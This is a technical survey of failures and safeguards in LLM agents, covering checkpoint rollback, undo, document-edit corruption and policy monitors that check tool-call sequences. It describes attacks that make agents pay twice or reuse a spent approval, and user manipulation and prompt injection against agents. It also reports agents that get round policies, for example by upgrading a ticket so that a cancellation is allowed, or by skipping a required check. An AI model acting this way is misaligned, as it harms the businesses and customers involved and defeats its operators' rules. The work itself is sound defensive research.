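Many frameworks save checkpoints of an agent's state so that it can continue after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the conversation but doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made. An ordinary program would repeat the same request with the same key, and the payment service would recognize the duplicate. A language model generates the request again and may produce a different one, which the service may not recognize as a duplicate. Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

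*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) demonstrated the problem with a simulated bank. An agent transfers 500 dollars to Bob under a reference number it generated. Bob also controls a service that confirms receipts, and a malformed reply from that service crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent generates a new reference number, and the bank pays again. The duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. Bob could repeat the attack, and each payment would look legitimate in the bank's records.

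Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make a used approval work again. In a second attack, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and directs it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts at this attack succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when it kept a list of used approvals.

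ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the new call means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the recorded result and doesn't run the call again.
- If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run.
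- If it would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence informs the agent before the attempt.

Zheng and colleagues have not implemented this design. They use a model for the comparison so that nobody has to specify which fields matter for each tool, but the model could make mistakes or an attacker could mislead it. With only four tools, the shop can list the fields and compare them in ordinary code. It should also store the idempotency keys outside the checkpoint and tie each one to the complaint, because a scaffold restored to a point before it created the key would create a new one.

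Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks and coding tools and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. Khan found that the documentation for three frameworks gives incompatible rules about repeating completed work when a run resumes. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run doesn't repeat completed work, but in Khan's test it did. LlamaIndex instructs developers to make earlier steps safe to repeat. LangGraph didn't repeat completed steps after a planned pause, but did after a crash.

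Restoring the agent to an earlier state also leaves many failures unfixed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. Going back to just before the first error would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

### Compensation and its limits

Once a wrong effect has left the pipeline, the system can only compensate for it. Patil and colleagues built GoEX on the idea that people can often judge a result more easily than a proposed action, so an agent should act first and let the user undo any mistakes.

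GoEX offers two kinds of undo for files and databases. Versioning uses Git or a database transaction that stays open until the user decides. This guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait. With reversal, the change takes effect at once and a language model writes a second command to undo it. GoEX tests both commands on a copy of the files, or on a miniature database that the model also writes. The miniature can omit the rows that the undo command would damage, so the test may pass when the real undo would fail.

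For outside services, GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with one that undoes it. If an action isn't in the table, the model proposes a way to undo it, and GoEX records whether that worked. Patil and colleagues concede that this guarantees nothing and describe their philosophy as letting the model be wrong at most once. One mistake may be acceptable with a chat message but not with a payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

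No action can reverse a sent email, so GoEX limits the damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use. It chooses them by searching the user's request for the name of a service. This test is crude because a request that says "don't use Slack" also contains the word "Slack".

Later systems return to the saga, in which every step has a compensating step. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM generates the compensations when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, and an undo agent reverts them if a severity measure worsens. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that SagaLLM relies on prompts even to find the inputs for the compensating calls, and that a model may invent those inputs. For a refund, the scaffold should save the order number, the amount and the key when the payment goes out, so no model has to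 reconstruct them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that other people's changes make compensation harder. If a second refund has raised the ledger total since the first, the shop should undo the first by subtracting 40, because restoring the old total would erase both refunds. Restoring old values from an undo file is therefore safe only if nobody else has changed the row since those values were saved.

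A compensation is also an action, and it can fail. If the shop charges the customer's card to recover a refund, the bank may decline the charge or the request may time out, so the charge needs its own idempotency key. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization for any compensation, so an agent allowed to pay refunds is not automatically allowed to charge cards. Zhu and colleagues' system does not compensate a step while a later step that depends on it still stands. For example, it would not reverse a refund that the shop has already confirmed by email.

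If the assistant has paid a customer 40 euros for a scratched lampshade when 20 would have been fair, the shop could still ask the customer for 20 euros back. Most shops would probably accept the loss and lower the limit for the next complaint.

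## Editing documents without changing the rest

When edit_ledger changes one row in a database, the other rows stay the same. But a model that edits a text file, such as a contract or a program, often writes the whole file out again, and it can get any line wrong.

### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage builds up over many edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 work environments across 52 professional fields, from accounting and Python code to crystallography and sheet music. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't concern.

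The benchmark needs no model answers because every task consists of an instruction and its inverse. One environment contains the ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model first has to split it into separate files by type of expense, and then merge these back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. Each instruction starts a fresh session, so the model can't refer back to the original. If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k$ interactions ($k/2$ round trips), the score is

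$$RS@k(s) = sim(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}).$$

The function $sim$ parses both documents and rates how similar their content is, from 0 to 1. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Laban and colleagues built a separate parser and similarity function for each field because general similarity measures missed too many such errors.

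All 19 models damaged the documents over 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with an average score of 80.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1 and GPT 5.4 with 71.5. These three models scored highest and lost about 25 per cent on average, while the average loss across all models was about 50 per cent. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 per cent in that field after 20 interactions. Most models met this threshold only in Python, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

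The best models damaged documents mostly by introducing errors rather than deleting content. For the two Claude models tested, missing content accounted for only 22 to 27 per cent of the damage. Errors are harder to spot than deletions, because a reader may notice that a document has shrunk but miss a changed figure.

Four of the models also did the tasks with tools, and all four did worse. The table shows their scores after 20 interactions.

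| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The models had tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python, but no tool for replacing a single passage. They often wrote whole files out again, so the test provides little evidence about tools designed for small edits. Laban and colleagues also stress that their harness was basic and that a more advanced one might do better.

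### How far the scores carry over

DELEGATE-52 excludes easy edits and requires every task to transform the document thoroughly, so almost all of it may legitimately change. Changing two lines of a ledger should cause less damage than these tasks do.

The score also can't show which half of a round trip went wrong. A failed merge counts against the model even if a real user would only have asked for the split. An incomplete split, meanwhile, may be easy to reverse and so score well. GPT 5.4, used as a judge, found that the models had only partly carried out 16.7 per cent of the sampled steps, so some scores may be too high. The method can't test irreversible edits or sessions in which the user corrects the model.

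The test was mild in other ways. In a separate experiment on document length, GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 per cent with 1,000-token documents and 59.9 per cent with 10,000-token documents. After public discussion of the paper, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) described the work as part of an effort to understand the gap between strong benchmark results and certain real-world tasks.

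Scores have risen fast. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at 14.7 per cent, while GPT 5.4, the newest GPT model in the test, from March 2026, finished at 71.5. Models released since then probably do better, so the 25 per cent figure may be out of date.

### Loss per interaction

A loss of 25 per cent over 20 interactions sounds like a small, steady leak. If a model lost the same fraction $r$ of what remained each time, then

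$$(1-r)^{20} = 0.75, \qquad r = 1 - 0.75^{1/20} \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4 per cent per interaction. The table compares this with the average score of the three best models.

| Interactions | Constant loss | Three best models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| 14 | 81.8 | 77.7 |
| 20 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

The real scores fall by about 2.5 per cent per interaction in the first round trip and 0.4 per cent in the last. The decline probably slows partly because most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeat earlier ones. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single task throughout each run, GPT 5.4's final score was about 87 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when the tasks varied.

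The averages also don't show how individual runs fail. For the three best models, 81 to 86 per cent of the total loss came from round trips that each lost at least 10 points, and 38 to 55 per cent of runs contained such a failure. A person who checks the first few edits and finds them clean therefore learns little about the next one. Comparing the whole document after every edit would be tedious for a person, but a program can do it with very little computation.

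### Four ways to write an edit

Such a comparison is easiest if the edit itself states what should change. Suppose the shop kept its ledger in a text file instead of a database:

```
1  Refunds, October
2  4398  lampshade  25.00  paid
3  4405  lamp       40.00  open
4  4417  lamp       40.00  open
5  Total paid       25.00
6  Note: 4398 asked for a receipt
```

The shop has paid the refund on order 4417, so line 4 should now show "paid" and line 5 should show 65.00. In a full rewrite, the model writes out all six lines. With search and replace, it quotes the old text and gives the new text. In a line-based diff, it gives line numbers, the lines to remove and add, and usually some unchanged lines around them. With structured operations, a program parses the file into records and the model calls a function such as `set_status("4417", "paid")`.

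| Format | Cost | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | Output grows with the document | An unrelated line changes or disappears | Only in a comparison with the original |
| Search and replace | The old passage and the new one | The model misquotes the old text, or the text occurs more than once | A misquote causes an error; a second match may cause a silent wrong edit |
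| Line-based diff | The changed lines, line numbers and surrounding lines | The line numbers or surrounding lines don't fit the file | Strict tools reject the edit; lenient ones may apply it in the wrong place |
| Structured operation | Few tokens, but a developer must write the parser and the functions | The model names the wrong record, or saving the file loses comments or spacing | The file remains valid, so a syntax check finds nothing |

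Search and replace can easily edit the wrong line. In the ledger, the text "lamp 40.00 open" matches both line 3 and line 4. If the model asks to replace it, a tool that takes the first match marks order 4405 as paid. Including the order number in the search text would prevent this.

Structured operations seem best for a ledger with a fixed format, because the program can calculate the total and the model never has to write it. They are less useful for a contract or an essay, where the change is a reworded sentence that no parser can provide a function for.

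### Copy-as-Decode

*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) proposes a format in which the model doesn't have to rewrite unchanged text. Its grammar lets the model either copy a range of lines from the original or write new text. For the ledger, the model would copy lines 1 to 3, write two new lines and copy line 6. Ordinary code then assembles the document. Grammar masking ensures that this code can always parse what the model wrote.

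The model can't introduce errors into the copied lines because it never generates their text. But the grammar still allows it to omit lines, duplicate them or put them in the wrong order. For example, if it copies only lines 1 and 2 before the new text, order 4405 disappears from the ledger.

Copying is also fast, because the server can process a copied span in one pass instead of generating it token by token. With two small Qwen models, this was 7 to 303 times faster for spans of 8 to 512 tokens. Liu calculates that whole edits could be at most 29 times faster for prose and about 3 to 4 times faster for bug fixes, if the model always picks the right spans.

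Liu compared four formats on 97 edits, of which 31 were to prose, 33 to Python and 33 to JavaScript.

| Format | Output tokens for all 97 edits | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | 26,729 | 0 |
| Search and replace | 4,640 | 11 |
| Line-based diff | 6,639 | 0 |
| Copy-as-Decode | 4,401 | 0 |

An oracle, rather than a model, chose these edits. This program already had the correct result, compared it with the original and derived the right edit in each format. A zero in the last column means that the format can express the edit and code can apply it, not that a model would get it right. The full rewrite gets a zero automatically because its output was the correct document.

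All 11 search-and-replace failures happened because the search text occurred more than once and the tool changed the first match. A tool that rejects ambiguous matches would have made these silent errors visible, and a model could then have quoted a longer passage. The savings also depend on length. For the short Python functions, a full rewrite took slightly fewer tokens than a diff (1,774 against 1,813).

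Choosing the right lines is the hard part. Liu took the oracle's edits for 482 documents and randomly shifted the start and end of each copied range by up to one line. Only 15 per cent of the results were still exactly right. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 385 examples, reproduced the reference solution in 17 of 99 attempts at Python bug fixes, and in none without training. The model is small, and the measure is strict because a different but working fix counts as a failure. Liu reports 80 per cent for GPT-5-mini with a version that only describes the format in the prompt. Still, line numbers are a risky way to refer to a passage, because an edit that is off by one line is still valid.

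### PatchWrite

A scaffold can also check the edited document and keep the old one if the check fails. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, applies this to papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that a compiler turns into a PDF. The model receives the source with numbered lines and names one range of at most 40 lines, together with its replacement. PatchWrite then applies the edit and runs two checks:

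- The compile gate runs the compiler and searches its log for fatal errors. It can't just look for a PDF, because the compiler often produces one despite an error.
- The evidence gate requires every citation to appear in the bibliography, a separate list of citations or the current version of the paper. Every experimental number must appear in the log of the experiment.

If both pass, the edited paper becomes the current version. Otherwise, the file stays as it was.

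In the main test, Yang inserted eight kinds of fault into 24 short manuscripts, which gave 192 repair jobs, and had scripts supply the correct repairs. PatchWrite preserved an unrelated sentence about a 12-layer encoder in all 192 jobs, while rewriting a whole section changed it in all 192, because the rewrite script always changed 12 layers to 16. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model would make such a change. The rewritten manuscripts still compiled and passed the evidence gate, so the gates would miss the change, and the protection came from limiting edits to a narrow range of lines.

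With the evidence gate off, an invented citation got through every time. The condition labelled "no compile gate" accepted no edits. Removing a check can't by itself cause rejections, so the compile gate was presumably still active and rejected an error that the test script had inserted.

Yang then had two models write the edits. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus produced an acceptable edit in 144 of the 192 jobs. In all 48 failures, the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. After Yang changed the prompt to tell the model to turn the line into a comment instead, PatchWrite accepted all 192 edits. The number of repaired manuscripts rose from 135 to 163, although the share of accepted edits that fixed the fault fell from 93.75 to 84.9 per cent. With the revised prompt, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 168 edits accepted and repaired 153 manuscripts.

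No accepted edit contained an invented citation, but in one case Qwen replaced a fake citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim. The evidence gate accepted the edit because it checks only whether a source is in the bibliography, not whether it supports the sentence.

PatchWrite's weakest point is that after a rejection it rewrites the whole section so that the job still finishes. This removes the protection just when the model is having trouble with the edit. For a ledger, it would be better to stop and ask an employee.

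Yang didn't test full-length papers or faults taken from real drafts, and gave each model only one attempt per job and prompt. The same pattern might work for code with a test suite or contracts with a compliance checker, but Yang hasn't tried either. Yang is affiliated with Solus, the writing platform that uses PatchWrite.

### One ledger edit from copy to commit

The shop can combine these ideas for the refund on order 4417. As in a tool's contract, the frame condition states what must stay the same. Let $D$ be the ledger before the edit, made up of the text $A$ before the permitted span, the span $S$ and the text $B$ after it. The edited ledger $D'$ must satisfy

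$$D = A\,S\,B, \qquad D' = A\,S'\,B,$$

where the new text $S'$ can be anything. Here, $A$ is lines 1 to 3, $S$ is lines 4 and 5, and $B$ is line 6. The edit then takes six steps:

1. The scaffold reads the file and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. This hash identifies the version.
2. It looks for the line that begins with 4417 and the line with the total. If it finds none or several of either, it stops. If they aren't next to each other, it permits two separate spans.
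3. It applies the model's edit to a copy of the file.
4. It checks that the copy begins with $A$ and ends with $B$, byte for byte, and that the two don't overlap.
5. It parses the copy and checks that the total equals the sum of the paid refunds.
6. It locks the real file and computes its hash again. If the hash is unchanged, the copy replaces the file. Otherwise, the scaffold discards the copy and starts over.

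The scaffold chooses the span in step 2 because the model could choose the wrong one, and the check in step 4 would then confirm only that nothing outside that span had changed. If the scaffold also assembles the new file from $A$, the model's text and $B$, the frame condition holds automatically and the check only guards against bugs. The check matters most when the model rewrites the whole file or edits it with a script.

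Step 6 prevents lost updates, which the frame check can't detect. Suppose that while the model is writing, an employee pays the refund on order 4405, marks it as paid and raises the total to 65.00. The model's copy still lists 4405 as open, but it passes the frame check because the scaffold compares that copy with the version the scaffold read at the start. The version check makes the commit fail, and the second attempt produces the correct total of 105.00.

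The lock works only if everyone uses it. Ordinary file systems have no command that replaces a file only if it still has a certain hash, so an employee's text editor could ignore the lock and save a change between the scaffold's check and its write. A database doesn't have this problem, so a shared ledger is safer in a database.

If the model edits the file with a script, the script may also change other files, so the comparison has to cover the whole folder. This wider comparison can cause false alarms. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a case in which a test program left behind an empty file, and the system blocked correct work because it couldn't tell the file from an undeclared change by the agent. The paper describes such wrongful blocking as the characteristic failure of these control systems. The shop can avoid most of it by listing the temporary files that its own programs create.

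A wrong edit inside the span can still pass every check. Suppose the model writes:

```
4  4417  lamp       20.00  paid
5  Total paid       45.00
```

Everything outside lines 4 and 5 is unchanged, nobody else has edited the file, and 25 plus 20 is 45. But the shop paid 40 euros, so the ledger is now 20 euros short. A narrower span that let the model change only the status and the total would catch this error, because the amount would stay at 40.00 and step 5 would reject any total other than 65.00. The scaffold would still accept the edit if the shop hadn't paid the refund yet, because these checks cover only the document, not the earlier calls.

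## Checking sequences of calls against a policy

Many calls are acceptable only in the right sequence, just as a ledger entry is right or wrong depending on whether an earlier call paid the refund. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only in certain cases, such as when the ticket is business class. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The policy allows each step on its own, but not an upgrade made to get around the condition on cancelling. The benchmark, τ²-bench, gave the agent full credit because the expected cancellation had taken place.

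A missing call can do as much harm as an extra one. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a recorded run of an agent that processed video from a car. One step estimated how the camera had moved, and the next used this estimate to mark moving objects. The rules required the agent to check the estimate before anything used it, but the agent never did. The final output had the right format and passed its own check, but a bad estimate could still hide a pedestrian from the driving software.

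Checking each call separately can miss both problems. A policy can instead be a rule about the whole trace. Conformance is then the share of runs in which no call broke the policy.

### A refund rule as a formula

Consider the rule "look up the order's owner before refunding, and refund only to the original payment method". Suppose issue_refund takes the payment method as an argument, as a tool from an outside supplier might. Let $t_i$ be the tool in call number $i$, $o_i$ the order number, $m_i$ the payment method and $r_i$ the result. The logged-in customer is $c$, and $paid(o)$ is the payment method that the database lists for order $o$. The rule is then

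$$\forall i:\; t_i = \text{issue\_refund} \Rightarrow \big(\exists j < i:\; t_j = \text{get\_order} \land o_j = o_i \land owner(r_j) = c\big) \land m_i = paid(o_i).$$

In words, the policy allows a refund only if an earlier lookup of the same order returned the customer as its owner and the money goes to the payment method in the database. In the two runs below, customer 88 has paid for the lamp with a card ending in 1881.

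| Call | Good run | Bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_order(4417) returns owner 88 | issue_refund(4417, 40, card 1881) |
| 2 | issue_refund(4417, 40, card 1881) | get_order(4417) returns owner 88 |

The formula is true for the good run. Call 1 isn't a refund, so the formula holds for it automatically. Call 2 is a refund, and the formula holds for it because call 1 is an earlier lookup of the same order with the right owner and the card matches the database.

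The bad run has the same two calls in the opposite order. Call 1 is a refund with no call before it, so no suitable $j$ exists and the formula is false, despite the later lookup. This refund happened to be correct, but if the order had belonged to somebody else, the shop would have found out only after paying. The second half of the rule, like the full contract for issue_refund, prevents refunds to a thief's card.

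A monitor can enforce the lookup rule by blocking any refund that would break it, because the calls so far always determine whether a refund would do so. Blocking can't enforce the rule "record every refund in the ledger afterwards". While the run continues, the entry may still come, and once the run has ended there is no call left to block. Computer scientists call the lookup rule a safety property and the ledger rule a liveness property.

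Some rules about the order of calls can be checked without the trace. For example, the execution layer could itself read the owner from the database, and the lookup would then be needed only to give the model the price. The trace is essential when it is the only record of a fact, such as the customer's confirmation of a cancellation.

### Agent-C

Agent-C, whose transition rules describe a run step by step, has its own policy language. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order. `Forall` and `Exists` put conditions on the arguments of all calls to a tool, or of at least one. The refund rule would look roughly like this:

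```
before(
  issue_refund(order=o, method=m), True,
  get_order(order=p),
  p == o && state(owner_matches(o)) == true
         && state(same_method(o, m)) == true
)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every refund. The `state` conditions read the shop's database. Agent-C treats a tool's result as plain text, so this version gets the owner from the database rather than from the lookup.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and translates both the trace and the policy into logic. Z3, a solver that determines whether a formula can be made true, then receives

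$$[\![\tau']\!] \land [\![\Psi]\!],$$

where $\tau'$ is the extended trace and $\Psi$ the policy. Agent-C allows the call if the solver finds at least one continuation of the trace that obeys the policy. It would be too strict to require that all continuations obey it, because every refund would then break the ledger rule immediately. If Z3 can't decide within two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call.

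The agent may not follow the continuation the solver found. When the model ends the run with an ordinary reply, Agent-C checks the finished trace again. If the ledger entry is missing, the run ends in an error state, but the refund has already gone out. Agent-C's compliance theorem covers only runs that end normally.

If a proposed call breaks the policy, Agent-C has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene during generation, as token masking does. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the finished call breaks the policy, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and lowers the chance of the same violation. Agent-C can't intervene during generation with commercial models, so it discards the whole response and sends the prompt again. After a set number of failures,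 it adds an error message to the conversation. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, where the same prompt mostly produces the same response. With that model, the error message therefore probably matters more than the repeated attempts.

With Qwen3-8B, both versions reached 100 per cent conformance, but the finer version completed 42.1 per cent of the shop tasks, compared with 36.5 per cent for the coarser one. It also generated 40 per cent fewer tokens on the shop tasks and 54 per cent fewer on the airline tasks.

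The next table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. With Agent-C, conformance was 100 per cent in every row. The paper's abstract gives higher average success rates, which don't follow from these figures.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
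| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

A run counted as a success only if it completed the task and obeyed the policy, so Agent-C could raise the success rate just by removing violations from runs that would have completed the task anyway. The effect is larger for weaker models. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B obeyed the policy in only 37.7 per cent of its shop runs. Agent-C raised its success rate from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent, but also raised its average time per task across both sets from 333 to 480 seconds.

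Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for the shop and 17 for the airline in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of the shop runs and 12 per cent of the airline runs, and GPT-5 did so in 4 and 2 per cent respectively. With Agent-C, neither model did so in any run. In a similar case from the ordinary tasks, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its system prompt prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

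### Soteria

He and colleagues have the model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a guarded transition system, which consists of states and transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and a guard is a condition that determines whether the transition may run. A plan for the broken lamp could look like this:

| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | get_order | Check |
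| Check | – | Pay if the customer owns the order and it has arrived, otherwise Escalate |
| Pay | issue_refund | Record |
| Record | edit_ledger | Notify |
| Notify | send_email | Done |

Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove three things about the plan:

- Every call satisfies its tool's precondition.
- The plan can't get stuck. If the Check state had no "otherwise" branch, an order that had not arrived would leave the agent with no next step.
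- Every path obeys the policy. For the proof, Soteria keeps a log of the calls on each path, and a record of which results each value came from. If the plan skipped the lookup, the log would contain a refund with no earlier call to get_order, and the proof would fail.

Soteria returns any failed condition to the model, which can retry up to eight times. Because the proof covers complete paths, it can also show that a ledger entry follows every refund. The proof assumes that the tools' contracts are accurate, and the plan can't contain loops.

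Developers can prepare verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations, and the model can use each one like a single tool. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans by GPT-5.4-mini passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and the plan may not be fully proven, because Soteria uses the best plan it has when the retries run out. A monitor therefore checks every proposed call against the trace before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can consult the remaining steps of the plan, minus any branches that earlier results ruled out. In a strict mode, the agent may make only the calls in the plan, which also blocks harmless extra calls, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer asked about.

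The 207 test tasks included 50 airline and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involves longer jobs with files and documents. Soteria had 100 per cent conformance with all four models, while no alternative exceeded 93 per cent. The alternatives were the bare model, a language model that judges each call, and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table compares Soteria with the best alternative in each case, again counting only runs without violations as successes.

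| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. These figures come from a single attempt per task. He et al. also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. In those runs, Soteria's lead over AgentSpec shrank to 2.8 percentage points (50.8 against 48.0 per cent), with overlapping confidence intervals.

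The proofs contributed little to these gains. When He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, verification raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44 to 46 per cent and left Gemini's at 32. Adding sub-plans raised the rates to 50 and 38 per cent, and adding the monitor raised them to 60 and 62. If violations are ignored, Gemini completed 62 per cent of the tasks both with and without the monitor, so the monitor raised its success rate only by removing violations. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor without a plan, which would have been the most useful comparison for a team deciding whether it needs planning.

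### LeanGuard

A monitor is itself a program and could misread a trace. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its monitor applies its policy correctly. The policies are written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. LeanGuard allows a call only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the evaluation produces no errors, so it denies the call if data is missing. Rules can refer to the previous event, to any earlier event, or to a condition that has held continuously since some event.

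The proof shows that, for every possible history, the code that makes the decision allows a call exactly when a separate definition of the policy does. That definition is written in temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about order in time. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof. The proof doesn't show that the policy is the right one or that the facts supplied to it are true.

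LeanGuard has strict rules for one such fact, the customer's consent. A confirmation applies to one exact call and can be used only once, and text in a tool's output that claims the customer agreed doesn't count. In the experiments, however, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks each from τ²-bench. Without LeanGuard, the models executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with LeanGuard they executed none. When the models learned only that a call had not run, task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent. When they also received the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9 per cent, which is not significantly different from either figure. The explanation did help agents recover. With it, they later met the missing requirement and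 carried out 9.1 per cent of the denied actions, compared with 5.5 per cent without it.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a denied call and prove that the policy allows it. Sankar and colleagues tried this on recorded denials. A wrong argument caused 252 of them, and the search found a permitted change for 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, it changed the refund's destination to the original payment method. The agents never received these repairs, so the effect on task success is unknown. A developer must also define which changes preserve the user's intent. For example, a customer who demanded a refund to PayPal may not want one to an old credit card.

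Strict policies can block attacks but also prevent an agent from completing harmless tasks. On DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agent's success rate on harmless tasks also fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The policy in this test allowed almost no changes. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the agent's success rate on them stayed at about 75 per cent, while that of direct attacks still fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

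### VIGIL

Li and colleagues designed VIGIL for skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. A skill's documentation often contains rules in ordinary English. VIGIL converts the trace into a list of events with named arguments, and a language model translates the documentation into formal statements about such events, in forms such as "this never happens", "this happens only after that" and "this must follow that".

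Because a trace is finite, VIGIL can expand every statement into one condition per event. For the car video, the step that used the motion estimate must come after an event that checked that estimate. Z3 then determines whether the recorded facts contradict the statement and, if they do, returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts. VIGIL uses this set to identify the offending call, which it can block.

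Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they selected and labelled themselves. The table compares it with AgentSpec and Progent, which decide on each call as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that judges the whole trace.

| System | Violations found, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
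| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage depends on the kind of violation. In 629 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a single call was usually enough to identify the violation, and VIGIL's F1 score was 94.2 per cent, against 94.1 for the judge and 91.9 for AgentSpec.

Some violations don't appear in the recorded trace. In one run, the agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rules required an integrity check between these two steps, but the trace contained only the call to the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. The shop would have the same problem if it allowed the refund assistant to run a script that both pays the refund and sends the email.

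VIGIL also checked 216 runs with published skills and raised 44 alerts, of which Li and colleagues confirmed 34 as violations. In one violation, a skill from the data company Databricks required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The version check didn't return the required result, but the agent used the program anyway. The external commands in these runs were dummies, so the test doesn't show how often an agent finishes its task after VIGIL blocks a call.

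### Blocking, regenerating and planning ahead

The systems differ in what happens when the model proposes a forbidden call, and this affects how many tasks it completes.

| Method | Test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block without explanation | LeanGuard, five Qwen models | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| Block and explain | LeanGuard, five Qwen models | 72.7 | 70.9 |
| Regenerate | Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5 | 80.5 |
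| Plan ahead, then block and explain | Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46.5 | 90.4 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Sankar and colleagues counted every completed task as a success, even if the agent broke the policy on the way. They found forbidden calls that changed something in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded runs. Leaving these runs out would lower the 72.7 per cent success rate by at most about two points, to roughly the rate with explanations. Blocking with an explanation therefore seems to reduce the success rate very little.

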